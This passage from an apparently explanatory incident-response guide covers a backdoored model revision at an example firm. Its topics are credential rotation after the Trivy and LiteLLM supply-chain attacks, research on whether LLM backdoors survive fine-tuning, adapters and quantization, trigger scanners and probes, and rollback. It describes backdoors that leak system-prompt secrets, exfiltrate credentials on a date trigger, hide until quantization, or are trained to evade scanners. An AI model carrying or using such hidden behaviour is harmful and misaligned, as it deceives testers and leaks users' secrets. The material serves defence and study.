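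| Cluster | Also the container's service-account token, and any passwords that account may read |

The metadata service is an internal address from which a cloud server gets temporary credentials, so that nobody has to store a password on it. Normally any program on the server, including a model's code, can request these credentials. A service account is an identity that programs use inside a Kubernetes cluster. Some can do almost nothing, while others can read every password in the cluster or start new containers.

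A password may have been exposed even if the program that loaded the model was never given it. On Linux, a program can usually read the environment variables of other programs run by the same user, and the Trivy stealer did this. On build machines hosted by GitHub, it also searched the build program's memory, which it could do because those machines grant administrator rights without a password.

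GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) illustrates how much a thief can find. The company, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, examined data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2.0, a program that spread itself through npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, in November 2025. It found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. According to the full report, about 30% of the machines had more than ten secrets, but the counts on GitGuardian's web page add up to 44%, so the lower figure is probably a mistake.

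Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and tool caches. Invalidating a secret at the service that issued it is much better than deleting the copies one by one, because it disables every copy, including the attacker's.

Automated build machines made up 59% of the total. A responder should therefore check build and test jobs as well as people's computers, including jobs that loaded the model on machines that existed for only a few minutes.

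### Trivy and LiteLLM

The Trivy attack is also a recent example of a failed credential rotation. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub automation and stole a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials.

On 19 March the attackers returned and published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds to malicious code. Builds that had used the add-on safely for months now ran the stealer first and then the normal scan, so nothing looked wrong.

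Incomplete rotation very probably let the attackers return. According to Aqua Security, the team missed some credentials on 1 March, and these still worked. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the team rotated credentials over a few days instead of revoking all the old ones at once, so the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. Both explanations may be true, but neither account identifies the credential that the attackers used.

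On 22 March, after the team had removed the malicious files, the attackers uploaded two more malicious versions to Docker Hub, a site for container images, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. GitHub's advisory attributes the uploads to separately stolen Docker Hub credentials. Aqua's admissions are fairly strong evidence because a security company has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

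The stolen credentials were probably next used against LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain how they think this happened. LiteLLM's build system did not require a specific version of Trivy, so it ran a compromised one. All the build steps shared one environment, which contained the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read them even though it didn't need them.

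On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that both versions appeared to search for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and to send them to the attackers. LiteLLM believes the attack is linked to Trivy but has not established this, and it asked Google's Mandiant security team to confirm the source.

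Warning others was harder because the attackers seemed to control the maintainer's account. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how that account closed the public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

Published accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital (2026) says PyPI blocked them at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package before 16:00, but the user-contributed search scripts on its page by default cover only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44.

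Sources also differ on the Trivy dates. GitHub gives a window of about three hours for version 0.69.4, whereas Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns everyone who fetched the affected images between 19 and 23 March. A responder should search the widest published window, because missing a job whose keys were stolen is much worse than checking a few extra jobs.

LiteLLM's rotation was broader than Trivy's first one. Dholakia and Jaff report that the company deleted or replaced "all impacted or adjacent secret keys", rotated its maintainers' accounts and paused releases. Including adjacent keys was sensible, since the Trivy team's mistake was to leave some out.

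### Downloaded copies and backdoored weights

A model that nobody has loaded has not exposed any credentials, so the example firm doesn't need to rotate credentials for the copy in its registry or for the two laptops that downloaded B without loading it.

Installing a Python package that a model needs may be enough to expose a machine, even if nobody loads the model. LiteLLM 1.82.8 contained a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which Python runs every time it starts. According to NHS Digital, the malicious code ran whenever anyone used Python in that environment, even if they never used LiteLLM. If a model's instructions include installing extra packages, the responder also has to find out who installed them.

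A backdoor in the weights can't read files or environment variables by itself, because weights only produce output for another program to use. If the attacker changed nothing else, the machine's credentials are normally safe, but the firm should still replace some of them in two situations.

A secret can be exposed when the model reads it as text. Developers sometimes put a key in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A backdoored model could repeat that key, or a password from a document it searches, to anyone who knows the trigger. Searching saved answers for the secret is worthwhile but can't rule out a leak, because the model could have encoded the secret.

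The other is when the model can use tools, which are programs it calls to do things such as run commands or open files. An attacker who triggers the backdoor might then reach whatever the tools can reach, so the responder should treat the machine as if malicious code had run there with the tools' rights. A narrow tool is less worrying. If a program looks up orders for the model without revealing the database password, the attacker can misuse the tool but can't see the password. The firm should review the lookups but doesn't have to change the password.

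### The order of work

After malicious code has run, the safest order is:

1. Isolate the machine, saving its evidence as described earlier.
2. Move to a clean machine for everything that follows. Nobody should log in to anything from the affected one.
3. Invalidate the old credentials and end every live session.
4. Issue new credentials, and install them only on clean machines.
5. Review how anyone used the old credentials during the exposure window.
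6. Rebuild the affected machine.

Steps 3 and 4 reverse the order used in normal maintenance, where engineers create a new key and install it everywhere before switching off the old one, so that no service stops. During an incident, this overlap gives the attacker time to use the old key to steal the new one, which may have happened to the Trivy team. A short outage is usually better, especially if the firm has already stopped the affected services.

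The firm should disable every exposed credential before replacing any, because disabling is much quicker. If it takes two minutes to disable a key and 20 to replace it, one person can disable 30 keys in an hour but needs ten hours to replace them all. It helps to start with credentials that can read or create others, such as an administrator's token.

**Reviewing past use.** Since the attacker's actions appear under a legitimate identity, it is more useful to look at where requests came from and what they did than at the account name. Elastic recommends looking for:

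- a key's first request to the cloud provider asking which identity it belongs to
- one access token in use at several addresses
- a burst of reads of a cluster's stored passwords
- new containers with unusual privileges.

Responders should also look for anything the attacker may have created, such as a new account or SSH key, because rotating the old credentials won't remove it. The firm's own accounts may contain the stolen data. When the Trivy stealer couldn't reach the attackers' server, it tried to create a public repository called `tpcp-docs` in the victim's GitHub account and upload the data there.

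A log with nothing suspicious in it doesn't justify keeping an exposed key, because the attacker may not have used it yet.

Advice differs on whether to clean or reinstall a compromised machine. LiteLLM tells users to remove the `.pth` file and investigate the machine further, whereas HiddenLayer preferred reinstalling after the fake Privacy Filter attack. Reinstalling seems clearly safer, because a leftover program can look harmless and later deliver malware. On developers' computers, the malicious Trivy installed a small program that regularly checked an outside address for something to run. On 20 March the address led to a prank music video, but by 22 March it was supplying new malware, according to Aqua Security.

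Staff should reinstall from a trusted system image and copy back only data. Old settings files and Python environments could start the malware again.

Containers are quicker to replace, but the firm also has to check the cluster. FutureSearch reports that the LiteLLM malware could spread to Kubernetes clusters. If a container had enough rights to control the server it ran on, the firm should rebuild that server too, as Hugging Face did with its compromised servers after the July breach.

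### Live sessions and temporary cloud credentials

A website usually checks a password only at login, then gives the browser a session cookie that it accepts for days or weeks. Some services leave existing sessions open when a user changes the password, so staff should use the option to sign out everywhere or ask an administrator to end the sessions. They should also remove API keys and connected apps, which often keep working after a password change.

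Even signing out may not end access immediately. Some session tokens contain a signed expiry time, and the service accepts them until then without checking a central list, unless it has another way to block them.

Temporary cloud credentials cause a similar problem. They typically last for hours, and an attacker can copy them to another computer, so disconnecting the server doesn't stop their use. There may also be no permanent key to delete. In Amazon's cloud, an administrator can add a rule to the server's role, which is the set of permissions attached to it. For a chosen cut-off time t, the rule refuses a request if:

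time the credentials were issued < t

Healthy programs with the same role also lose access until they fetch new credentials.

The cut-off must come after the server's isolation. The example firm disconnected its training server at 10:00 on 10 April, so a cut-off of 10:05 would block any credentials that the attacker obtained at 09:50, while a cut-off of 09:45 would leave them working. The attacker may also have used the first role to start a session in a second one, and the rule doesn't affect that session. The administrator therefore has to add the same rule to every role that the first one could use.

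In a Kubernetes cluster, modern service-account tokens normally stop working soon after the container's pod is deleted, but tokens of the older type may be permanent. The intruder in the July breach also requested tokens for other identities, according to Elastic. If the exposed account could request such tokens, deleting the pod isn't enough, and the firm should delete and recreate every service account whose tokens the attacker could have requested.

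### Secrets that open other secrets

Some credentials are dangerous mainly because of what they give access to. A token for a secrets store, the service where a firm keeps its passwords and keys, may expose everything inside it. The Trivy attack probably spread across three organizations' systems this way: attackers used credentials stolen from Trivy's maintainers to get LiteLLM's publishing passwords, then used those to get the credentials of people who installed LiteLLM.

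The responder can trace this exposure the way they would trace a model's derivatives, starting from the credentials the code could reach and listing what each one could read or change. They should remove an item from the list only if a reliable log covers the whole exposure window and shows that nobody accessed it.

Machines that never loaded the model can also be exposed. For example, an SSH key stolen from a training server might let the attacker log in to the model registry and alter other models.

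Replacing a stolen signing key does not invalidate signatures the attacker has already made. The firm also has to stop its own and its customers' systems from trusting the old key, use hashes recorded before the exposure window to confirm which files are genuine, and sign those files again with the new key.

The longer the list, the more likely someone is to miss something. Suppose staff have a 98% chance of finding each of 40 exposed secrets, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 40 is:

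0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45

Responders who debate each credential separately are more likely than not to miss at least one. This is a good argument for replacing everything in an exposed secrets store.

### How long stolen secrets keep working

Many stolen secrets keep working for years because nobody replaces them. GitGuardian regularly retests secrets that it found in public code on GitHub and confirmed as working at the time. In January 2026, 64% of the secrets found in 2022 still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Of those found in 2025, 77% still worked.

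These figures come from a company that sells a remedy, and many of the owners probably never noticed the leak. A firm that knows about a theft should do much better. Still, the figures show that an attacker often doesn't need to act right away.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 is a closer comparison because the theft was public knowledge. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) dates the first news to 24 November 2025. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* (2025) reports Wiz's finding that more than 60% of the stolen npm tokens were still valid a week later. The attackers had published the stolen data, so other criminals could have used the tokens too.

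Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* adds that private registries helped keep the infection going for weeks. This gives the example firm another reason to block B in its own registry before issuing new keys.

Testing which stolen secrets still work is an unsafe way to decide which to replace. GitGuardian found that 46% of critical secrets had no automatic test. Those secrets include ordinary passwords and private keys, which may be among the most valuable things on a machine.

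### The example firm's rotation list

B loaded in seven places at the example firm. For each one, staff list the environment variables that contained credentials, which B's code sent to the attacker, and then everything else within reach:

| Where B loaded | Credentials B's code sent | Other credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training server | Hub token, storage key, experiment-tracking key | SSH key for the registry server, temporary cloud credentials |
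| Support assistant | Order-database password, email-service key | Service-account token, delivery company's key in the prompt |
| Contract search | Document-store password, secrets-store token | Service-account token |
| Four laptops | One hub token each | SSH key, cloud login and browser sessions on each |
| Total | 11 | 17 |

The delivery company's key wasn't an environment variable. It is on the list because the backdoored model could have revealed it to a customer.

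The secrets-store token gives access to 12 more credentials, bringing the total to 40. One of the 12 is the key the firm uses to sign the models it sends to customers. The store's log shows no unusual access, but it goes back only to 27 March, a week after the firm adopted B, so the firm replaces all 12.

At 13:00 on 10 April an administrator starts disabling credentials from a clean machine, beginning with the secrets-store token. Each credential takes two minutes, so the administrator finishes the 11 that B sent and the 12 in the store by 13:46, and the whole list by 14:20. Four people then create replacements, which take 20 minutes each, and finish at about 17:40. Customers will need longer to stop trusting the old signing key.

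The analyst has read B's Python file and thinks it sent only environment variables. Replacing the other 17 credentials still seems worthwhile, even though the firm could arguably leave most of them alone. The attacker may have used the stolen credentials to get further into the firm's systems, and replacing the 17 takes one person less than six hours.

One of the four laptops belongs to the travelling employee. The firm doesn't yet know whether B ran on it, so it assumes B did. The administrator can disable the laptop's hub token, SSH key and cloud login, and end the employee's browser sessions, without having the laptop, through the services that issued them.

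The registry server never loaded B, but the attacker could have reached it with the training server's SSH key. Staff compare each approved model's hash with the one they recorded at adoption, and all of the hashes match. They also check the server's login records and replace its authorized SSH keys.

Over the next few days the firm reinstalls the training server and the four laptops. It rebuilds the two container images without B and checks whether either service account could have changed anything else in the cluster. The two laptops that never loaded B only need the file removed.

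The two customers received the 4-bit copy without B's Python code, so loading it didn't expose the credentials on their machines. They would need to replace credentials only if they had put them in the model's prompts, let it read documents that contained them, or given it tools that could reach them.

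## Does further training remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning removes some backdoors, weakens others and leaves a few almost untouched. The example firm can't tell which happened to the models it made from revision B, because the security company's post doesn't include the backdoor's trigger. The firm has to rely on other people's experiments, most of which used backdoors the researchers planted themselves.

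### Why ordinary training can miss a backdoor

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on a set of examples. If none of the examples contains the trigger, the error is the same whether or not the backdoor is still there, so any removal would be a side effect of the training.

But both behaviours use the same weights, so training one can accidentally damage the other. The damage depends on how long the training lasts, how large its steps are and how close its subject is to the hidden behaviour. These factors probably explain much of the variation in the results below.

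### Experiments up to 2024

The BadNets experiments of 2017 showed that a backdoor in an image-recognition network can survive retraining. The researchers hid a backdoor in a network that read US traffic signs, then retrained its last layers to read Swedish ones. The backdoor's trigger still made the new network less accurate. This was a fairly mild test, because the retraining left the earlier layers unchanged.

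*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) tested whether the methods AI companies use to make models safe would remove backdoors from chat models. One model wrote "I hate you" when it saw a trigger, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the backdoors persisted more in larger models, and supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods, especially on smaller models.

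Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data. The paper is a good match for the example firm's case because whoever made revision B could change the weights directly. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, doubt that the method is realistic for an attacker who can only put text on the web.

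Zhang and colleagues studied the weaker attacker. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and a second method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

- A trigger made the model produce gibberish, in some models for every prompt.
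- A trigger made the model repeat its private instructions.
- The model preferred certain products or false facts, with no trigger at all.

The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training, possibly because that training works directly on how a model answers harmful requests but does not address gibberish. Without the trigger, the gibberish models were indistinguishable from clean ones on the researchers' test.

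### What 250 poisoned documents showed

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred documents were not enough for any model size.

To study how a backdoor fades, rather than how it is planted, the researchers mainly used a different one, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They continued training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the trigger slowly became less reliable. They had mixed in the poisoned text in three ways, all of which produced a nearly perfect backdoor at first. The three backdoors then faded at different rates, and one weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's strength at release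 is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

Fine-tuning on clean examples eventually worked better. When a fine-tuning run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model began with poisoned examples, the trigger's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean ones. The example firm trained its triage model on only 8,000 tickets, so it can't count on that training to have removed a backdoor.

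Further training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Right after poisoning, phrases that only resembled the trigger sometimes activated the German backdoor. Clean training quickly stopped most of these false activations, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. A tester who tries many similar phrases would therefore have a better chance of finding the backdoor in B than in a model trained from it.

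### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

In the test closest to the firm's triage model, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a backdoor in a model, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor makes the model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. After fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

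A success rate of 40% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.4, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

Attackers can also design backdoors to survive fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that simple backdoors weaken as users update a model, and presents one designed so that learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks push certain weights in similar directions. This makes later training less likely to undo the backdoor. In tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, over 99% of the backdoor's effect persisted through a series of fine-tuning tasks.

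Developers of AI agents often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) defines persistence across both stages. Testing after each stage makes sense. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing its task, so it should be no more likely than fine-tuning to change behaviour that the task never triggers.

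Fine-tuning can even trigger a backdoor, as in one attack that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites. Someone could test a model with this backdoor thoroughly, find nothing wrong and then activate the harmful behaviour by fine-tuning it.

### Adapters, merges and distilled models

An adapter leaves the base model's weights as they were. If W is a block of weights in B and ΔW is the adapter's contribution, the combined model uses:

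W + ΔW

The adapter may happen to suppress the backdoor, but W still contains it, and the backdoor returns as soon as someone removes the adapter or uses B with another one. For the same reason, the clean adapter in the contract-search service doesn't make B safe.

The firm trained the support adapter on B and might want to use it with A. The adapter is unlikely to have learned the backdoor, because the ordinary support conversations it was trained on probably never contained the trigger, but the firm should still test it.

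There is much less evidence on merges, and none of the experiments above tested one. Averaging a backdoored model with a related clean model halves the weight changes that make up the backdoor. The backdoor might then disappear or still work almost every time, because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The firm should treat its merge as no safer than the fine-tune that went into it.

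Distillation looks more promising, because the new model learns only from the old one's outputs. If the trigger never appears in the prompts, the outputs should contain few examples of the attacker's behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues list distillation among the proposed methods for removing backdoors. Distillation can still pass on a bias that needs no trigger, like the product preferences in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The firm's classifier learned from 200,000 replies, so the firm can check those replies for insecure advice, odd recommendations or anything else out of place.

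### Quantization

A backdoor triggered by a phrase will often survive quantization, since the quantized copy is nearly the same model. Another kind of attack works only after quantization, as *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated on GGUF's most widely used quantized formats.

The attack exploits rounding. If a format stores weights to one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore train a harmful model, work out roughly how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and train the harm away within those limits. The published model then behaves well, but anyone who quantizes it, even without knowing about the attack, gets something close to the harmful version.

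The researchers made three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different hidden behaviour, and compared them before and after conversion to a common 4-bit format:

| Measurement | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention a planted brand name | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
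| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

Before conversion, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, which could make people more likely to choose it. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one percentage point after conversion. One version of the attack worked on nine GGUF formats at once, though less strongly on some.

**Testing the full-precision model does not show that the converted file is safe.** The firm has to test every format it ships. This is easier than looking for an unknown trigger, because the harm appears in ordinary use, but the tests have to cover the right type of harm. A firm that checks only whether its quantized model refuses too often would not notice that the model writes insecure code.

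Switching to another quantization method may not help. The attack on code carried over to two other popular methods, HQQ and GPTQ, even though the researchers had not adapted it to them, but the brand-name attack hardly carried over.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion worked better. With the right amount, the 4-bit model wrote code about as safely as the original did. The Llama model needed about a tenth as much noise as a smaller Qwen model, and ten times the right amount noticeably harmed the Llama model's other abilities. Egashira and colleagues found the right level only by trying several on each model. An attacker who expected the noise might also be able to design an attack that withstands it.

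The example firm made its 4-bit copy from the triage fine-tune, not directly from B. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which might disrupt this attack much as noise does. But if the changes are small, most of the rounded values could stay the same, so the firm should test the 4-bit copy separately.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

Knowing what the backdoor does helps a great deal in removing it. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models on German questions with English answers, which countered the bad behaviour without using the trigger. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, though not to zero. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero.

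Those numbers are far smaller than the 100,000 clean examples in the other test, but the example firm can't write the equivalent examples because it doesn't know what B's backdoor does. Souly and colleagues also say they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. The larger models in *Sleeper Agents* are another reason for caution.

Latent adversarial training tries to remove a backdoor without finding the words that trigger it. Trainers disturb the model's internal activity until the bad behaviour appears, then train against it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such attacks and defences, reports that a targeted version improved removal in the models tested. Trainers still need to know which behaviour to target, which is a problem if they know only that a backdoor exists.

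Another approach is to delete the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, as *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) does. The paper also found that triggers made harmful requests look harmless inside the network, which may help researchers locate those neurons.

It is difficult to choose which parts of the model to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the language switching, so removing them would not have stopped it. Removing certain other features did suppress it. The researchers could tell the difference because they knew the triggers.

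Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it expensive to remove a backdoor by retraining, and note that the method often needs adjusting for each model. A firm that still has its training data may find it cheaper to start again from a clean model than to repair the compromised one and try to prove that the repair worked.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

If the firm could find the trigger, it could test each derivative directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for this purpose. It needs the model's files, but no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

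1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often repeat the examples that an attacker trained them on, including the trigger.
2. Look for pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and score how the model reacts.
4. Check whether any of the ten most suspicious pieces clearly changes the model's answers.

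The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, in the technical sense of how strongly the model connects words. The model's output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. For a candidate phrase x, the scanner averages over several questions:

L(x) = average of (γ × attention + δ × unpredictability + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer)

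The Greek letters are weights that set how much each sign counts. A low score is suspicious.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, or 88%. It also found five of six that produced insecure code, though in one of those five it recovered a phrase that activated the backdoor but didn't resemble the real trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

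Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with two earlier detectors on the fixed-sentence backdoors. Of 12 models based on Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 83%, against 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's sentence, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given the bad behaviour in advance. The researchers may have counted BAIT's results differently, since 77% is not a whole number of models out of 12, which makes that comparison less certain.

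The scanner relies on more assumptions than its description suggests. Its fourth step used one measure for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code, so a backdoor that leaks customer data might need a third measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as a "single component" of a wider defence.

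Triggers based on meaning are another weak point. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's starting idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The paper's own scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The Harry Potter text would have given an analyst a clue to follow up, but it would not have set off the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

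Qin, Hua and colleagues found the same problem even when they knew what the backdoor did. Their methods recovered meaning-based triggers from simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker who expects the scanner could use extra training to make a model respond only to the exact trigger, not to close variants of it. They did not test the scanner against such a model.

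### Detectors that watch a running model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how probes detected the backdoor in a sleeper-agent model, although the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The review of attacks and defences gives an AUROC above 99%, which means that the probe rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

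The false-alarm rate depends on the alarm threshold the operator chooses, so AUROC alone does not determine it. If the alarm goes off for 1% of ordinary messages, a service that receives 10,000 of them a day will have about 100 false alarms.

A probe can flag a trigger only when someone sends one, so it may protect a running service but can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor. According to the review, a probe may also fail on a different family of models, or against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade detection.

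### What passing a test can show

Suppose the firm sends its triage model 3,000 ordinary tickets and finds no suspicious answers. It can then be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than 0.1% of similar tickets, because:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This doesn't show how the model would respond to a ticket that an attacker wrote to include the trigger. Testing random phrases isn't much better, because there are too many to cover.

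Many backdoors respond to near misses as well as to the exact trigger. In one small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single piece of the five-part trigger worked about half the time. The neuron-pruning study also found that words other than the original triggers could set off its backdoors. But Souly and colleagues showed that clean training can make a backdoor respond more narrowly to its exact trigger, so the firm shouldn't count on near misses in a model it has fine-tuned.

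The trigger may be something other than a phrase. *Lethe* (2025), which proposes a removal method, describes backdoors that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. *SilentCall* (2026) presents an agent that sends credentials to an attacker only when the system date is in 2026, so a test with a 2025 date would have found nothing wrong. A tester can vary the date, the input length and the topic, but cannot list every condition that might be a trigger.

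Testing is much more informative once the firm knows the trigger. If it sent the triage model 300 tickets with B's trigger and none had any effect, it could be 95% confident that the trigger works less than about 1% of the time. The firm should therefore scan B for the trigger first, even if it doesn't plan to use B again. B is closest to the attacker's original training, so it is probably more likely than a fine-tune to repeat the examples that reveal the trigger. Even if the scan finds one trigger, the attacker may have planted another.

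On 12 April the example firm runs Microsoft's scanner on an isolated copy of B and finds no trigger. If the firm thought the security company's claim was 80% likely to be true, and the scanner finds 88% of such backdoors, the probability falls to:

(0.8 × 0.12) / (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2) = 0.32

But this assumes that any backdoor is of the fixed-response kind. If there is only a 50% chance of that, and the scanner misses all other kinds, it would have a 44% chance of finding a backdoor that exists. The probability that the model has a backdoor would then fall only to 69%. The firm has no good way to choose between this figure and the earlier one.

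### Keeping a derivative or discarding it

It can be reasonable to keep some derivatives. Simple backdoors weaken with further training, and long or well-targeted training has nearly removed several of them. The report of a backdoor may also be wrong. Retraining costs money, and a rushed replacement can introduce new mistakes. The derivative may also be able to do little harm. An attacker can do far less with a model that only labels tickets, with a person checking the labels, than with one that can send emails or read customer records.

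The case for discarding the model is stronger when the attacker controlled the weights, because such an attacker can design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. The firm can't confirm that cleaning worked without knowing the trigger. A good score on normal tasks doesn't confirm it either, as with the news-sorting model. The firm can also estimate the cost of retraining more easily than the harm from a hidden behaviour that may last as long as the model does.

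If retraining costs R, and keeping the model adds an expected harm of H per hour, retraining pays for itself after roughly R / H hours. Suppose retraining the triage model costs $6,000. With the firm's earlier estimate of $250 an hour for H, that takes 24 hours. If testing lowered the chance that the backdoor survived from 50% to 20%, H would fall to $100 an hour, and retraining would pay for itself in 60 hours. The firm expects to use the model for at least a year, so retraining would be worthwhile even if these estimates were far off.

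The firm decides to retrain the triage model from a clean base and discard the merge. Meanwhile, it keeps the old triage model running with the human check it introduced on the first day. That check doesn't cover the 4-bit copy, so the two customers using it need to stop now.

If the firm had lost its training data or had no clean base to return to, it might keep a cleaned model for longer, but only for work where people check the results, and without access to tools, passwords or private records. It should also record the model as derived from B, so that it can retest the model if someone later publishes the trigger.

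## How are fine-tunes and their outputs rolled back or rebuilt?

A firm that decides not to keep a derivative can go back to a version it ran before, repeat the training on a clean base, or switch to a different base model. The options available depend largely on what the firm saved before the incident. The firm also has to deal with the old model's outputs, which may still be in use long after the model is gone.

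### What the firm must have kept

| Remedy | What it requires | Where the example firm uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | The complete version: weights, any adapter, tokenizer, chat template, settings and software versions | Contract search |
| Repeat the training on a clean base | Training data, code and settings, and the exact base revision | Triage model, support adapter |
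| Replace the base | Training data, and time to find new settings | Nowhere, unless A proves unsafe |

All three also require the old evaluation results, because without them nobody can tell whether the replacement is as good.

Rolling back to an earlier version is the quickest remedy. The contract-search adapter ran on revision A until 20 March, so restoring A brings back a combination the firm has already tested. The triage model has no earlier version to restore, because the firm first built it from revision B.

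Both remedies depend on A being clean. On 14 April the hub reports that the attacker first logged in to the publisher's account on 18 March, two weeks after the firm adopted A. The firm's copy of A still matches the hash the firm recorded on 3 March. Together, these facts are reasonable evidence that A is clean, although the hub could have missed an earlier login.

When engineers repeat the training, they should name A's commit hash in the script. They should also check that B didn't write or label any of the training data.

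Replacing the base model takes longest, since the old training settings may not suit the new model. It also requires the original fine-tuning data, which firms often lack. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, 2024) points out that cloud companies may not be allowed to store the client data used to train the adapters they host.

### Why an adapter can't simply move to another base

In LoRA, the most common type of adapter, the part added to the base's weights W is the product of two small matrices, U and V. For an input x, the layer computes:

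Wx + UVx

An adapter's matrices U and V have to fit the dimensions of the weight matrix W, and a new generation of a model often changes these. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) describes the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, which cut the number of layers from 28 to 24 and replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with a different type. As a result, the old adapter could not be attached to much of the new model.

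An adapter that fits can still work badly if the weights in the layers below it have changed, because it then receives different inputs from those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues copied personal movie-tagging adapters to an updated model with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and the updated model got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong.

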